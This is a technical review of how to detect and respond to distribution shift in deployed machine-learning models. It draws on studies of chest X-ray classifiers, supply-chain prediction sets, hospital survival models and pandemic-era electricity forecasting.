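The pandemic may still have harmed the model, because the stable AUC shows only that it ranked patients about as well as before on the 14 findings it was built to detect. COVID-19 was not one of those findings, so failing to recognise it did not lower the model's score. Kore and colleagues warn that a classifier may call an unfamiliar disease normal. The "true" labels also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and a shift in the reports could make those labels wrong.

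What the monitor could detect depended heavily on sample size. In a simulation, Kore and colleagues replaced a growing part of the new sample with X-rays of men. With 4,000 images in each sample, the test became significant at the 5% level when they had replaced 40% of the new images. If half the patients were initially men, that would raise the share of men to 70%. With 500 images in each sample, the p-value never fell below 0.1. The pandemic comparison used samples of 500, so the change it detected was probably large. A small hospital could need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

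The monitor was also more sensitive to some groups of patients than others, for reasons the researchers could not explain. It went off when 5% of the sample was replaced with patients aged 18 to 35, raising their share from 6% to about 11%. For patients over 65, 30% of the sample had to be replaced, raising their share from 62% to about 73%. Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because inpatients, who made up 57% of patients, were easier to detect than outpatients, who made up 19%. A hospital therefore can't assume that such a monitor protects all its patients equally.

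When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospital sites, the averaged performance scores moved by less than 3%, while F1 scores for single diseases moved more. An average over 14 findings can hide a decline in any one of them, since a drop of 0.14 in one score lowers the average by only 0.01. But testing each disease separately raises the chance of a false alarm. Fourteen independent tests at the 5% level have a 51% chance of producing at least one, and Kore and colleagues found the single-disease scores very noisy.

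### Changing a model's internals without changing its outputs

It is hard to be sure that a change in real data is irrelevant to a model, but Badea and colleagues constructed changes that are known to be irrelevant. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers, which each turn an image into a representation of 1,024 numbers and compute every output as a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant.

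A tiny version shows the trick. If a model has two internal numbers, a and b, and its output is 2a + b, then adding 1 to a and subtracting 2 from b leaves the output exactly as it was. In general, if W is the matrix of output weights and h the representation, any change δ with Wδ = 0 has no effect, because

W(h + δ) = Wh

The two classifiers have 18 outputs, but seven never vary because their weights are so close to zero. The other 11 depend on 1,024 internal numbers, which can change in 1,013 independent directions without affecting any output.

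Badea and colleagues shifted the representations of 2,000 X-rays along such a direction by three different amounts in each classifier, for six shifts in all. No output moved by more than 0.00000000000005. A monitor that compared the 64 main components of the representation flagged all six shifts, while a monitor that compared five of the outputs flagged none. The first monitor's alarms were correct, because the representations had changed, but it would have been wrong to infer from any of them that the model's predictions had changed noticeably.

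Altering the images themselves, rather than choosing a convenient direction, has a similar but less complete effect. Badea and colleagues altered the X-rays in ten ways, such as blurring, rotation and added noise, each at three strengths. For the median alteration, 86% to 87% of the squared change in the representation lay in directions with no effect on the five outputs they studied. The alterations were far from random, since the remaining 13% or so was over 25 times what a random direction would give. Still, most of the change that a representation monitor measures here doesn't affect the predictions.

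The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of the 60 tests (30 alterations on each of two classifiers), and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each gave false alarms in one or two tests out of 30, so oversensitivity doesn't explain the gap. But the representation monitor missed all six further changes that Badea and colleagues had placed outside its 64 components.

They then asked which signals could predict the amount of harm. For each signal, they fitted a simple rule relating its size to the rise in Brier score, using nine kinds of alteration in one classifier, and tested the rule on the tenth kind in the other classifier. The benchmark ignored the signal and always predicted the average harm. Each cell below gives the rule's average error divided by the benchmark's, so a value above 1 means the rule predicted harm less accurately than the benchmark.

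| Signal | Brier score | Log loss | Calibration error | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in average output probability | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| Distance between output distributions | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Shift in average representation | 1.04 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Distance between representation distributions | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
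| Shift in average raw pixels | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

A shift in the average probability was the best signal of worse calibration but the worst signal of a drop in AUC, because AUC measures only how the model ranks patients, and a shift in the average reveals little about ranking. It is more surprising that the representation signals predicted drops in AUC, since much of the movement in the representation has no effect on the outputs. A likely reason is that heavier blurring both moves the representation further and does more damage to performance, so the size of the movement can predict harm without causing it.

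Only the Brier column was part of the planned analysis, and the alterations were artificial. The researchers also kept both classifiers even though their AUCs, 0.73 and 0.71, were below the minimum of 0.75 set in advance. Two newer networks that did reach 0.75 gave the same result on changes with no effect on the outputs, with the representation monitor flagging all six and the output monitor flagging none. The ranking of signals might still depend on a model's quality, though the algebra doesn't.

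### One pandemic, eight supply-chain models

In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) compared eight models under the same real shift. Each model predicts one detail of a sales record, such as the payment terms or shipping point. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July 2020, and tested them on later data.

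These models give a set of answers instead of a single one. The method adds up the answers' probabilities from highest to lowest and keeps each answer whose running total does not exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95 and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the running totals are 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so the set contains the first two answers. Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true answer. Lee chose each threshold on the calibration data to give coverage of about 90%, which should persist as long as new cases resemble the calibration cases.

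The table gives coverage averaged over 50 training runs. The top input's share, explained below, measures how much a model depends on a single input.

| Model predicts | Coverage, Feb–July 2020 | Coverage, later | Drop (points) | Top input's share | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 | 54.2% | +4.0 |
| Shipping condition | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 | 50.7% | +11.9 |
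| Sales group | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 | 47.3% | +1.0 |
| Shipping point | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 | 48.8% | +13.1 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 | 28.9% | +63.4 |
| Plant | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 | 23.9% | −8.7 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 | 23.7% | +7.6 |
| Sales office | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 42.6% | −0.2 |

When Lee repeated the exercise using only pre-pandemic data, training on 2018 and testing on the second half of 2019, no model's coverage dropped by more than 2 points.

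Three standard shift detectors reported a change for all eight models, but the strength of their signals had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the drop in coverage. Eight cases are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but there is reason to expect a weak one, because a detector that uses only inputs cannot rank models that share them. The five models that work on whole orders use the same inputs, with the same average shift, yet their coverage fell by between 0.1 and 77.1 points.

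"Reported a change" also covers some very weak signals. Lee counted any population stability index above 0.002 as a change, whereas the convention in credit scoring is to worry above 0.1. Another detector used a classifier trained to tell old records from new, which was right over 99.9% of the time. Since the records include document numbers, which are nearly all new in each period, the classifier would probably have done as well in a year when nothing happened.

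#### How much a model depends on one input

The measure that followed the damage better describes the model instead of the data. SHAP values divide each prediction among the inputs according to how much each one contributed. Lee averaged their absolute sizes over the calibration period and calculated the share that belonged to the largest:

C = φ₁ / (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_p)

where φ₁ is the average for the most important of the p inputs. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between C and the drop in coverage was 0.83. As with stand-in features, the danger is that the input stops being informative. The shipping-condition and sales-group models leaned most on the document number, and only about 2% of all the document numbers in the training and test data appeared in both. The sales-office model also had a high C, but it could draw on a code for the sales organisation whose values mostly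 carried over, and it lost almost nothing.

This makes C a reasonable prompt for a closer look before deployment. It isn't yet a dependable predictor, for several reasons:

- It depends on the type of model. The correlation was 0.83 for LightGBM, the boosted-tree method in the table, but 0.55 and 0.67 for two other boosted-tree methods, 0.30 for random forests and 0.43 for a small neural network. Only the first was statistically significant.
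- Models with more possible answers also lost more coverage, with a correlation of 0.74. Eight models are too few to separate the two explanations. In a larger set of 16 tasks, C did better than the number of answers.
- Eight of those 16 tasks came from outside the supply chain, and four of the eight had no real shift. Among the rest, a C of 49.8% correctly pointed to one collapse of 82 points, but a C of 21.1% gave no warning of an average drop of 16 points in another.
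- Lee chose the suggested warning level of 40% after looking at the supply-chain models.

Which tasks failed depended on the model. With CatBoost, another boosted-tree method, coverage fell by 1 point instead of 72 on the shipping-condition task, and by 62 points instead of 19 on the shipping-point task. The data and the pandemic were the same, so the shift alone can't determine how much harm a model suffers.

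#### Accuracy up, coverage down

The last column of the table shows that the shipping-condition model's accuracy rose by 12 points even though its coverage collapsed. Lee explains that coverage depends on whether new scores match those from the calibration period, which accuracy doesn't measure. Overconfidence is one possible cause of the mismatch. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the threshold is 0.95, the running total passes the threshold at once, and a strict version of the rule leaves that answer out. The three worst models did become more confident after the shift. A monitor that estimated accuracy from average confidence would have correctly reported that all three had become more accurate. Someone who used only each model's top answer may have had no reason to complain, but the sets left out the true answer most of the time.

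Retraining every quarter raised the shipping-condition model's coverage by 19 points and the payment-terms model's by 16, but left the sales-group model's at 2%. These figures come from single training runs, and even the 19-point gain was not statistically significant after correction for testing three models. Retraining may therefore not fix a model even when an operator has correctly identified that it is doing worse.

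### Whether to monitor the inputs at all

Many researchers think a monitor should raise an alarm only when performance has fallen. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test follows this principle by checking for a rise in error beyond a tolerance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises ordinary shift detectors for raising alarms about harmless changes, and proposes a monitor designed to ignore them. The practical worry is alarm fatigue, because staff who have investigated many harmless alarms may ignore the next one. Badea and colleagues' results suggest how common such alarms can be. Calibration improved in 22 of their 60 tests, and the representation monitor raised an alarm in 58, so at least 20 of its alarms came when calibration was improving.

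The position depends on a good definition of harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests monitors for a pretrained model of tabular data, calls a shift benign if accuracy changes by less than 4.8 percentage points, and treats any alarm about such a shift as unnecessary. The figure comes from a bound on sampling noise with 1,280 cases. With 100,000 cases, the same bound would be about 0.5 points, so a drop of 4 points would count as harmful even though the model and its users were the same. The tolerance should depend on how much harm a mistake does. The sample size should affect only how soon anyone can tell that the model has exceeded that tolerance.

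The case for watching inputs as well as performance is that outcomes may come late and averages can hide damage. Kore and colleagues add that a shift can make an audit misleading. In their example, a hospital checks a model's alerts every month for 90 men and 10 women, because its patients once had that mix. It finds 7 wrong alerts among the men and 2 among the women, an error rate of 9%. If the mix reverses and the hospital keeps checking 90 men and 10 women, it will still measure 9%, while the true rate is about 19%. (Kore and colleagues print 9.8% and 23%, which don't follow from their counts, but their argument still holds.) Comparing the audited patients with the hospital's current patients would expose the problem immediately.

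Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, argue for detecting shifts without waiting for outcomes. They studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their monitor compares the model's outputs, so it needs no outcomes. At one hospital it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. Both changes came with a drop in performance for some patients. After the BNP change, for example, the AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The monitor found no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, with a more sensitive one, although an engineer would expect such a change to cause trouble. It also found no shift for the pandemic as a whole, and detected one in April 2020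 only with a rolling 14-day window.

An input alarm can be useful even when the model is fine. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on stored images from two British hospital trusts. At the trust where they could analyse the inputs, the unusual images mostly had quality problems that staff could fix, while the tools' outputs remained stable for most findings. They also tracked how often radiology staff accepted the tools' answers. At one trust, acceptance rose from session to session. This may mean that readers had begun to trust the tool too readily, which neither an input monitor nor a measure of the tool's accuracy would reveal.

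The two positions are closer than they look, because much of the dispute is over what should follow an alarm. Badea and colleagues recommend checking scanners, settings and data sources in response to a change in the representation alone. They would require evidence from the outputs, from delayed outcomes or from a rule agreed beforehand before withdrawing or recalibrating the model. Kore and colleagues suggest using an input alarm to decide when to collect new labels. That seems sensible where the monitor is usually quiet, but in Lee's supply chain, where the detectors responded to everything, it would have meant labelling all the time. The absence of an input alarm also doesn't rule out harm, so it is safer to label a small random sample of cases on a fixed schedule and use input alarms as a reason to collect more.

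### Tracing an alarm to its cause

Once outcomes confirm that performance has fallen, the average error is little help in deciding what to repair. Suppose the utility's average percentage error rises from 2% to 3%. Forecasts may have become slightly worse for every day of the week, or the error may have risen from 2% to 9% on Mondays and stayed at 2% on the other six days. In the second case, retraining the whole model to fix Mondays could make the forecasts for the other days worse.

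#### Which cases got worse

When many subgroups are tested, the model will appear to do worse on some of them by chance, just as when many diseases are tested. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* avoids this by splitting the data, using one part to find a subgroup on which the model seems to do worse and the other to test whether it does. To prevent alarm fatigue, someone who knows the field must first set the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop in performance worth an alarm. The method tests separately for decay caused by a change in the inputs and decay caused by a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, because the two may affect different people.

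#### Which variables are responsible

If a test finds a subgroup where the model has become worse, the method then tests whether a shift in each variable, or small set of variables, could explain the decline on its own. It lists the variables for which the data don't reject that explanation. This reverses the logic of an ordinary significance test, and with little data a variable may stay on the list only because the test was too weak to rule it out. The listed variables are therefore best treated as candidates to investigate.

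In one case, a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital lost 6.1 points of accuracy when researchers moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. In a subgroup with 42% of the patients at the second hospital, it lost 15.4 points. The main suspected cause was the number of earlier emergency visits. Both the distribution of this variable and its relation to readmission seemed to have changed, which suggested that it no longer meant the same thing. The researchers then found that the two hospitals extracted it differently from their records. After they corrected this, the loss of accuracy from changed inputs was no longer statistically significant.

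#### New inputs, a new relation or a broken record

The difference between new inputs and a new relation matters because they need different remedies, as Cai and colleagues showed with their employment model. But a recording fault can look like either. Suppose that, at the music service whose database replaces some listening counts with zeros, 100 of 1,000 subscribers really have stopped listening. Half of them will leave, compared with only 4% of the other 900. If the fault erases the counts of half the active subscribers, the records show 550 people with no listening, of whom 50 + 18 = 68 will leave. The chance that an apparently inactive subscriber leaves has dropped from 50% to about 12%, so the relation between listening and leaving appears to have changed even though subscribers are behaving as before.

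If the model were retrained on those records, it would give inactivity too little weight, and its predictions would be wrong again once someone repaired the database. An engineer should therefore check the records for faults before concluding that the world has changed. Leest and colleagues point out that engineers can use logs of table joins and update times to identify faults they couldn't find from the data alone. They also warn against judging a fault by its size, since a short delay in updating one important input may do much more damage than losing a whole group of columns.

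#### Repairing only what broke

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* also tested whether a diagnosis leads to a better repair. A model of public health insurance coverage, trained on census data from Nebraska, was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana. The method attributed the drop to demographic variables in a subgroup containing about half of the new cases. Updating the model only for that subgroup, using only those variables, raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.748. Retraining it for everyone with all the variables raised the AUC to 0.730. The 95% intervals for the two repairs overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. But full retraining also made the model worse for some people for whom it had worked adequately, and this decline was not visible in the overall AUC.

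These tests need a fair number of outcomes from both periods. The hospital study had about 7,000 patients from each site. The bank can't run the tests on new borrowers until their year is up. Until then, it can look for possible causes by comparing inputs, inspecting its logs and checking which kinds of applicant its model now scores differently.

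## Updating the model and what that does to the signal

After an alarm, an operator can wait, recalibrate the model, retrain it on recent data, switch to an older model trained in similar conditions, or stop using the model. Updating the model also changes its later errors, so a monitor that worked well before the update can mislead afterwards.

### Choosing a response

Waiting makes sense when the cause, such as a storm, will probably pass soon. Recalibration adjusts the model's output with one or two numbers and suits a model that still ranks cases correctly but gives probabilities that are too high or too low. Retraining can correct for a changed relation between inputs and outcome, but it needs enough outcomes from the new period. Returning to a stored model helps only if earlier conditions have come back. Withdrawing the model is best when no repair is ready and using the model leads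 to worse decisions than having none.

*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) offers a simple rule for choosing between waiting and retraining. Retrain when

P(shift) > churn cost / bias cost

The churn cost is the cost of replacing a model that was fine, including the risk that the new one is worse. The bias cost is the cost of the errors that build up if a real shift goes uncorrected. If retraining costs the utility $10,000 and an uncorrected shift would cost $50,000, it should retrain once the probability of a shift exceeds 20%. But a shift that lasts only a week might cost $5,000, and then retraining isn't worthwhile even if the shift is certain. So the operator also needs to estimate how long the shift will last. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) similarly makes the best schedule depend on the model's future performance.

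Retraining after an alarm can work less well than retraining on a fixed schedule. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the two on data streams in which the relation between inputs and outcome changed halfway through. Each model could retrain only 5 to 20 times, and the old version stayed in use until the new one was ready. On artificial data, models retrained on the fixed schedule were 8.6 to 16 percentage points more accurate after abrupt and gradual changes. Retraining after alarms did better only when two regimes alternated.

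The alarms' settings explain part of this result. Dasari had tuned both alarms on abrupt changes. One went off when the error rate over the last 200 cases passed 27%, while the normal rate was 23.8%. Over 200 cases, the error rate has a standard deviation of about 3 points, so chance alone would push it past 27% about 14% of the time. This alarm used up most of its retraining budget before the real change. The other alarm, ADWIN, missed gradual changes and often left much of its budget unused.

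The choice hardly mattered for models that also made a small update after every case. But Dasari tested only linear models whose outcomes arrived immediately, so the tests don't cover the bank's situation.

### Windows, forgetting and the Kalman filter

The simplest way to keep a model current is to refit it to a sliding window of recent data. Suppose the utility forecasts each day's demand as the average of the last 28 days. Fourteen days after a sudden change, half the window comes from the new period, and after 28 days all of it does. A shorter window adapts faster but gives noisier forecasts, because it averages fewer days.

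Exponential forgetting reduces the weight of old data gradually, like the exponentially weighted average used for alarms. With a weight of 0.9 per day, each day's data count for 90% as much as the next day's. After n days of new data, the new period's share of the total weight is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

The new data make up 47% of the forecast's total weight after six days and 52% after seven, so they take about a week to outweigh the old data. They reach 90% after 22 days. The forecast is about as noisy as a plain average of 19 days. With a weight of 0.99, the noise drops to that of a 199-day average, but the new data take 69 days to reach half the total weight.

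Obst and colleagues used forgetting in a way that needs little new data. They kept the curves that relate demand to temperature and the other inputs, and re-estimated only a multiplier for each one. They chose the forgetting rate that worked best in the last year of the training data, when nothing unusual had happened. That may partly explain why the updated model's error was still 3.94% in the first month of lockdown, compared with 4.83% for the frozen model.

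A Kalman filter can change how fast it adapts. In its simplest form, demand y is an underlying level θ plus noise, and the level moves a little each day:

y_t = θ_t + ε_t

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_t

The noise ε has variance σ², and the daily movement η has variance Q. The filter keeps an estimate of the level, along with P, the variance of that estimate's error. Each day it goes through four steps:

1. Forecast demand as the current estimate of the level.
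2. When the actual demand arrives, compute the gain, K = P / (P + σ²).
3. Move the estimate by K times the forecast error.
4. Replace P with (1 − K)P + Q.

Suppose the observation noise has variance σ² = 1, and let Q be the variance of the level's daily change. If Q is zero, the Kalman filter treats the level as constant. Its gain, the fraction of each new error it adds to the estimate, is only about 1% after 100 days, so the estimate barely responds to a change. If Q is 0.011, the gain settles at 10%, which is equivalent to multiplying the weight on past observations by 0.9 each day.

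If the operator knows that a break has occurred, they can raise Q to 1 for that day only. P then jumps to 1.1, and the gain on the next three days is 52%, 35% and 26%. Over those three days, the estimate closes 77% of the gap between the old level and the new one, compared with 27% under ordinary forgetting. The gain then falls back towards 10%, so the forecasts become steady again. Obst and colleagues did the same with all their multipliers at the start of the lockdown. The drawback is that after a false alarm, the next day's noise moves the estimate by half its size instead of a tenth.

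### How updating hides a change

Suppose demand drops by 5 and stays there, and the noise variance is 1. The table compares a model with a daily forgetting factor of 0.9 to a frozen copy.

| Days of new data | Weight on new data | Updated model too high by | Its mean squared error | Frozen copy's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0 | 26.0 | 26 |
| 3 | 27% | 3.6 | 14.3 | 26 |
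| 7 | 52% | 2.4 | 6.7 | 26 |
| 14 | 77% | 1.1 | 2.3 | 26 |
| 30 | 96% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 26 |

After a month, the updated model's error has returned to normal, but demand is still 5 lower. Quality engineers call this forecast recovery. Dyer, Adams and Conerly (2002), in *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts*, found that it significantly affects how control charts perform. The thesis *MONITORING AUTOCORRELATED PROCESSES* explains that forecast recovery leaves only a limited time to catch the shift.

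A slow change may never show up in the updated model's error. If demand falls by 0.02 a day, the updated forecast settles at 0.2 too high, which raises its mean squared error only from 1 to 1.04. Over a year demand falls by 7.3, and the frozen copy's mean squared error reaches about 54. *Learning under Concept Drift* notes that models that adapt continuously usually don't detect changes.

The utility should therefore keep a frozen copy of the old model and run it on the same inputs, even if nobody uses its forecasts. If the copy's error stays high while the updated model's error falls, the old regime hasn't returned and the update is working. If both stay high, either demand has become harder to predict or the update has failed. If the copy becomes more accurate than the updated model, the old regime has probably come back. After five years, though, the copy's error would also include the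 effect of every electric car bought since it was frozen, so it makes sense to freeze a new copy each year and keep the older ones.

Some methods use a similar comparison to decide when to switch models. *LUNAR* (2020) runs a stable model beside one trained on a recent window and declares a change when the recent one becomes more accurate. If demand merely becomes noisier, both models get worse and neither gains an advantage. *DriftSurf* (2020) responds to an alarm by training a new model for a trial period, and switches to it only if it does better than the old one over that period. A false alarm is then less likely to replace a good model with one trained on a few days of data. But if the trial is too short, the new model may do worse even after a real change, because it has had little data to learn from.

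### A new baseline after retraining

A retrained model needs its own reference period and alarm threshold. Suppose the utility's old model had a normal error of 1.4% and an alarm threshold of 2%. A model trained on eight weeks of lockdown data might have a normal error of 2.2%, so the old threshold would trigger an alarm most days. If the utility trains on the first 60 days after the change and uses the next 30 as the reference period, it has no reliable monitor for the new model until 90 days after the change.

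The form of the threshold also matters. *AdaptLSTM* signals a change when the average recent error exceeds a set multiple of the average reference error. Early versions set the threshold a number of standard deviations above the average, but single errors varied so much that this never triggered an update in any of four test scenarios.

Resetting the baseline after each retraining can also hide a gradual decline. If each retrained model's normal error is 10% higher than the last one's, the error will be 61% higher after five retrainings, possibly without triggering an alarm. A fixed limit on error avoids this. It would also catch cases where retraining doesn't help, as with one of Lee's supply-chain models.

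### Survival models that update themselves

In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (2022), Levy, Coppa and colleagues tested automatic model updates at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. Their main model uses six inputs, such as age and blood test results, to estimate a COVID-19 patient's chance of surviving 28 days. They trained it on 7,346 patients admitted by 23 April 2020 and tested it on 25,677 admitted over the next two years. Survival rose from 77.0% in the early data to 89.1% in the later data, so a model that wasn't updated became too pessimistic.

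The monitor measures the average gap between predicted and observed survival rates in a window of 2,000 patients, which moves forward 500 patients at a time. It updates the model whenever the gap exceeds 0.03. The researchers compared several kinds of update.

| Update | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.758 |
| Adjust a constant | 0.021 | 0.753 |
| Adjust a constant and a slope | 0.016 | 0.755 |
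| Re-estimate the model with the same inputs | 0.014 | 0.749 |
| Re-estimate it and choose the inputs again | 0.019 | 0.758 |

Adjusting one constant removed most of the calibration error. In a logistic model, the constant adds the same amount to every patient's log-odds of survival. Adding 0.89 raises a patient's predicted survival from 77.0% to 89.1%, and would raise another patient's from 50% to 71%. Levy and colleagues chose the version with a constant and a slope, partly because it needs fewer patients than re-estimating the whole model.

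The frozen model, which was never updated, had a negative net benefit over a wide range of risk thresholds, meaning that the harm from unnecessary interventions outweighed the benefit from correct ones. If no update had been available, this would have been a good reason to withdraw the model. The updated models generally had a positive net benefit.

Levy and colleagues allowed for the 28-day wait for outcomes before applying each update, and found that ignoring the wait made the results look too good. The results may still be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the window size and threshold using data up to November 2021, which covers most of the test period. The threshold was also strict enough that the original model could have triggered an update even without a shift, since its calibration error was already 0.047 at a hospital left out of its training data.

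### Returning to a stored model

Retraining from scratch is wasteful if an earlier regime has returned. STAD, a system for detecting anomalies, keeps an autoencoder and a summary of its codes for each past regime. When a statistical test finds that recent codes differ from earlier ones, STAD compares the recent codes with the stored summaries. If a summary is close enough, STAD reuses the autoencoder for that regime. Otherwise, it trains a new one. The current autoencoder stays in use until the switch.

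*STAD*, by Li and Müller, tested the system on daily COVID-19 infections and deaths in Germany. The first autoencoder was trained on data from March to May 2020, and from June the system received one week of data at a time. By April 2021 it had detected four changes, all near major turns in the epidemic. It trained new autoencoders after the first three. After the fourth, around March 2021, it reused the one from late September to early December 2020.

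The match is weaker evidence than it sounds. Each code has only three numbers, which STAD converts into shares that add up to 1. It then summarises a regime by averaging those shares, so two periods with the same averages count as the same regime even if the shares varied much more in one than in the other.

Li and Müller also checked whether STAD gave high anomaly scores to 11 weeks with public holidays, when the reported numbers were unusual. The ten highest-scoring weeks in each regime included 90% of these holiday weeks. But with four regimes, those lists could cover about 40 of the roughly 47 weeks, so choosing weeks at random would have done nearly as well. STAD also raised false alarms at the start of each new regime, before it had switched autoencoders.

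*State-Transition-Aware Anomaly Detection Under Concept Drifts*, by Li and Müller, tests STAD, a method that reuses stored models, on artificial data and real records from servers and forests. On the larger server dataset, in which one machine's data kept returning, STAD had an AUC of 0.763. An LSTM forecaster scored 0.578, and HTM, an established method, scored 0.762 but took much longer to run. The forecaster did better than STAD on the forest data, with 0.977 to 0.751, and on artificial series that changed a little at every step. Stored models therefore look most useful when a familiar regime returns abruptly. The results also depend on how closely a regime must match an earlier one to count as the same. With a loose limit, STAD recognised only two regimes, and with a very strict one it trained a new model after almost every change.

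### A lockdown carried forward for a year

An updated model can also learn a temporary pattern too well. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (Zimmermann and Ziel, 2024) forecasts demand in 24 European countries up to a year ahead. Its model estimates the general level of demand by exponential smoothing and assumes the latest level will last for the whole year. This helps when demand has settled at a new level, for example after a lasting change in industry.

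In France, the model gave each new week an average weight of 0.33 in its level estimate. The lockdown lasted about eight weeks, and by the end those weeks would have had 96% of the weight. Demand recovered quickly afterwards, but forecasts made that spring kept the lockdown level and were too low for much of the following year. Zimmermann and Ziel estimate that the lockdown cut French demand by 5.6 gigawatts, more than the model's average error of 3.8 gigawatts. A day-ahead forecaster with the same weights would have recovered within a few weeks, but a company that had used the April forecast to plan a year of maintenance would have been left with a plan that assumed too little demand.

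Zimmermann and Ziel tried removing the level estimate, and also tried keeping it and adding a variable that marked the lockdown weeks. The table shows the average absolute error in gigawatts over the whole study.

| Country | With level estimate | Without it | With it and lockdown dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3.761 | 3.527 | 3.601 |
| Germany | 2.324 | 2.404 | 2.292 |

Removing the level estimate helped in France but hurt in Germany. Marking the lockdown weeks helped in both countries, but it relied on the lockdown's end date, which a forecaster in April 2020 didn't know. Zimmermann and Ziel argue for keeping the level estimate because lasting shifts in demand occur. They suggest combining it with models whose forecasts return gradually to the earlier level.

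### Telling a temporary shock from a lasting change

The most obvious evidence is how long a change has lasted. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) requires a new pattern to stay stable for some time before treating it as drift rather than noise. *Black-Mamba* (2026) accumulates evidence of error but lets it fade, so only persistent disturbances cause an update. In six artificial scenarios, it achieved 98.9% of the improvement from continuous updating with far fewer updates. But such rules filter out only short shocks. The change during the French lockdown was temporary, yet after five weeks it had lasted long enough to satisfy most of them.

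The cause is often more informative about whether a change will last. A lockdown ends when the government lifts it, but a demolished factory won't be using electricity again next month. Places further along in the same event can also help, although recovery speeds differ, and Italy's demand recovered faster than France's. The best test is whether the frozen copy's error returns to normal once the cause is removed. If it does, the change was temporary. If part of the increase remains for months after offices reopen, some habits have probably changed for good.

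A forecaster who has to commit before then can weight the drop by the chance that it lasts. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a drop of 5.6 gigawatts will last all year and a 70% chance that demand will soon recover. Carrying the whole drop forward gives an expected squared error of 22, apart from noise, and ignoring it gives 9.4. Forecasting a drop of 1.7 gigawatts, which is 30% of 5.6, gives 6.6. The forecaster can revise the 30% as offices reopen and the frozen copy's error falls or stays high.
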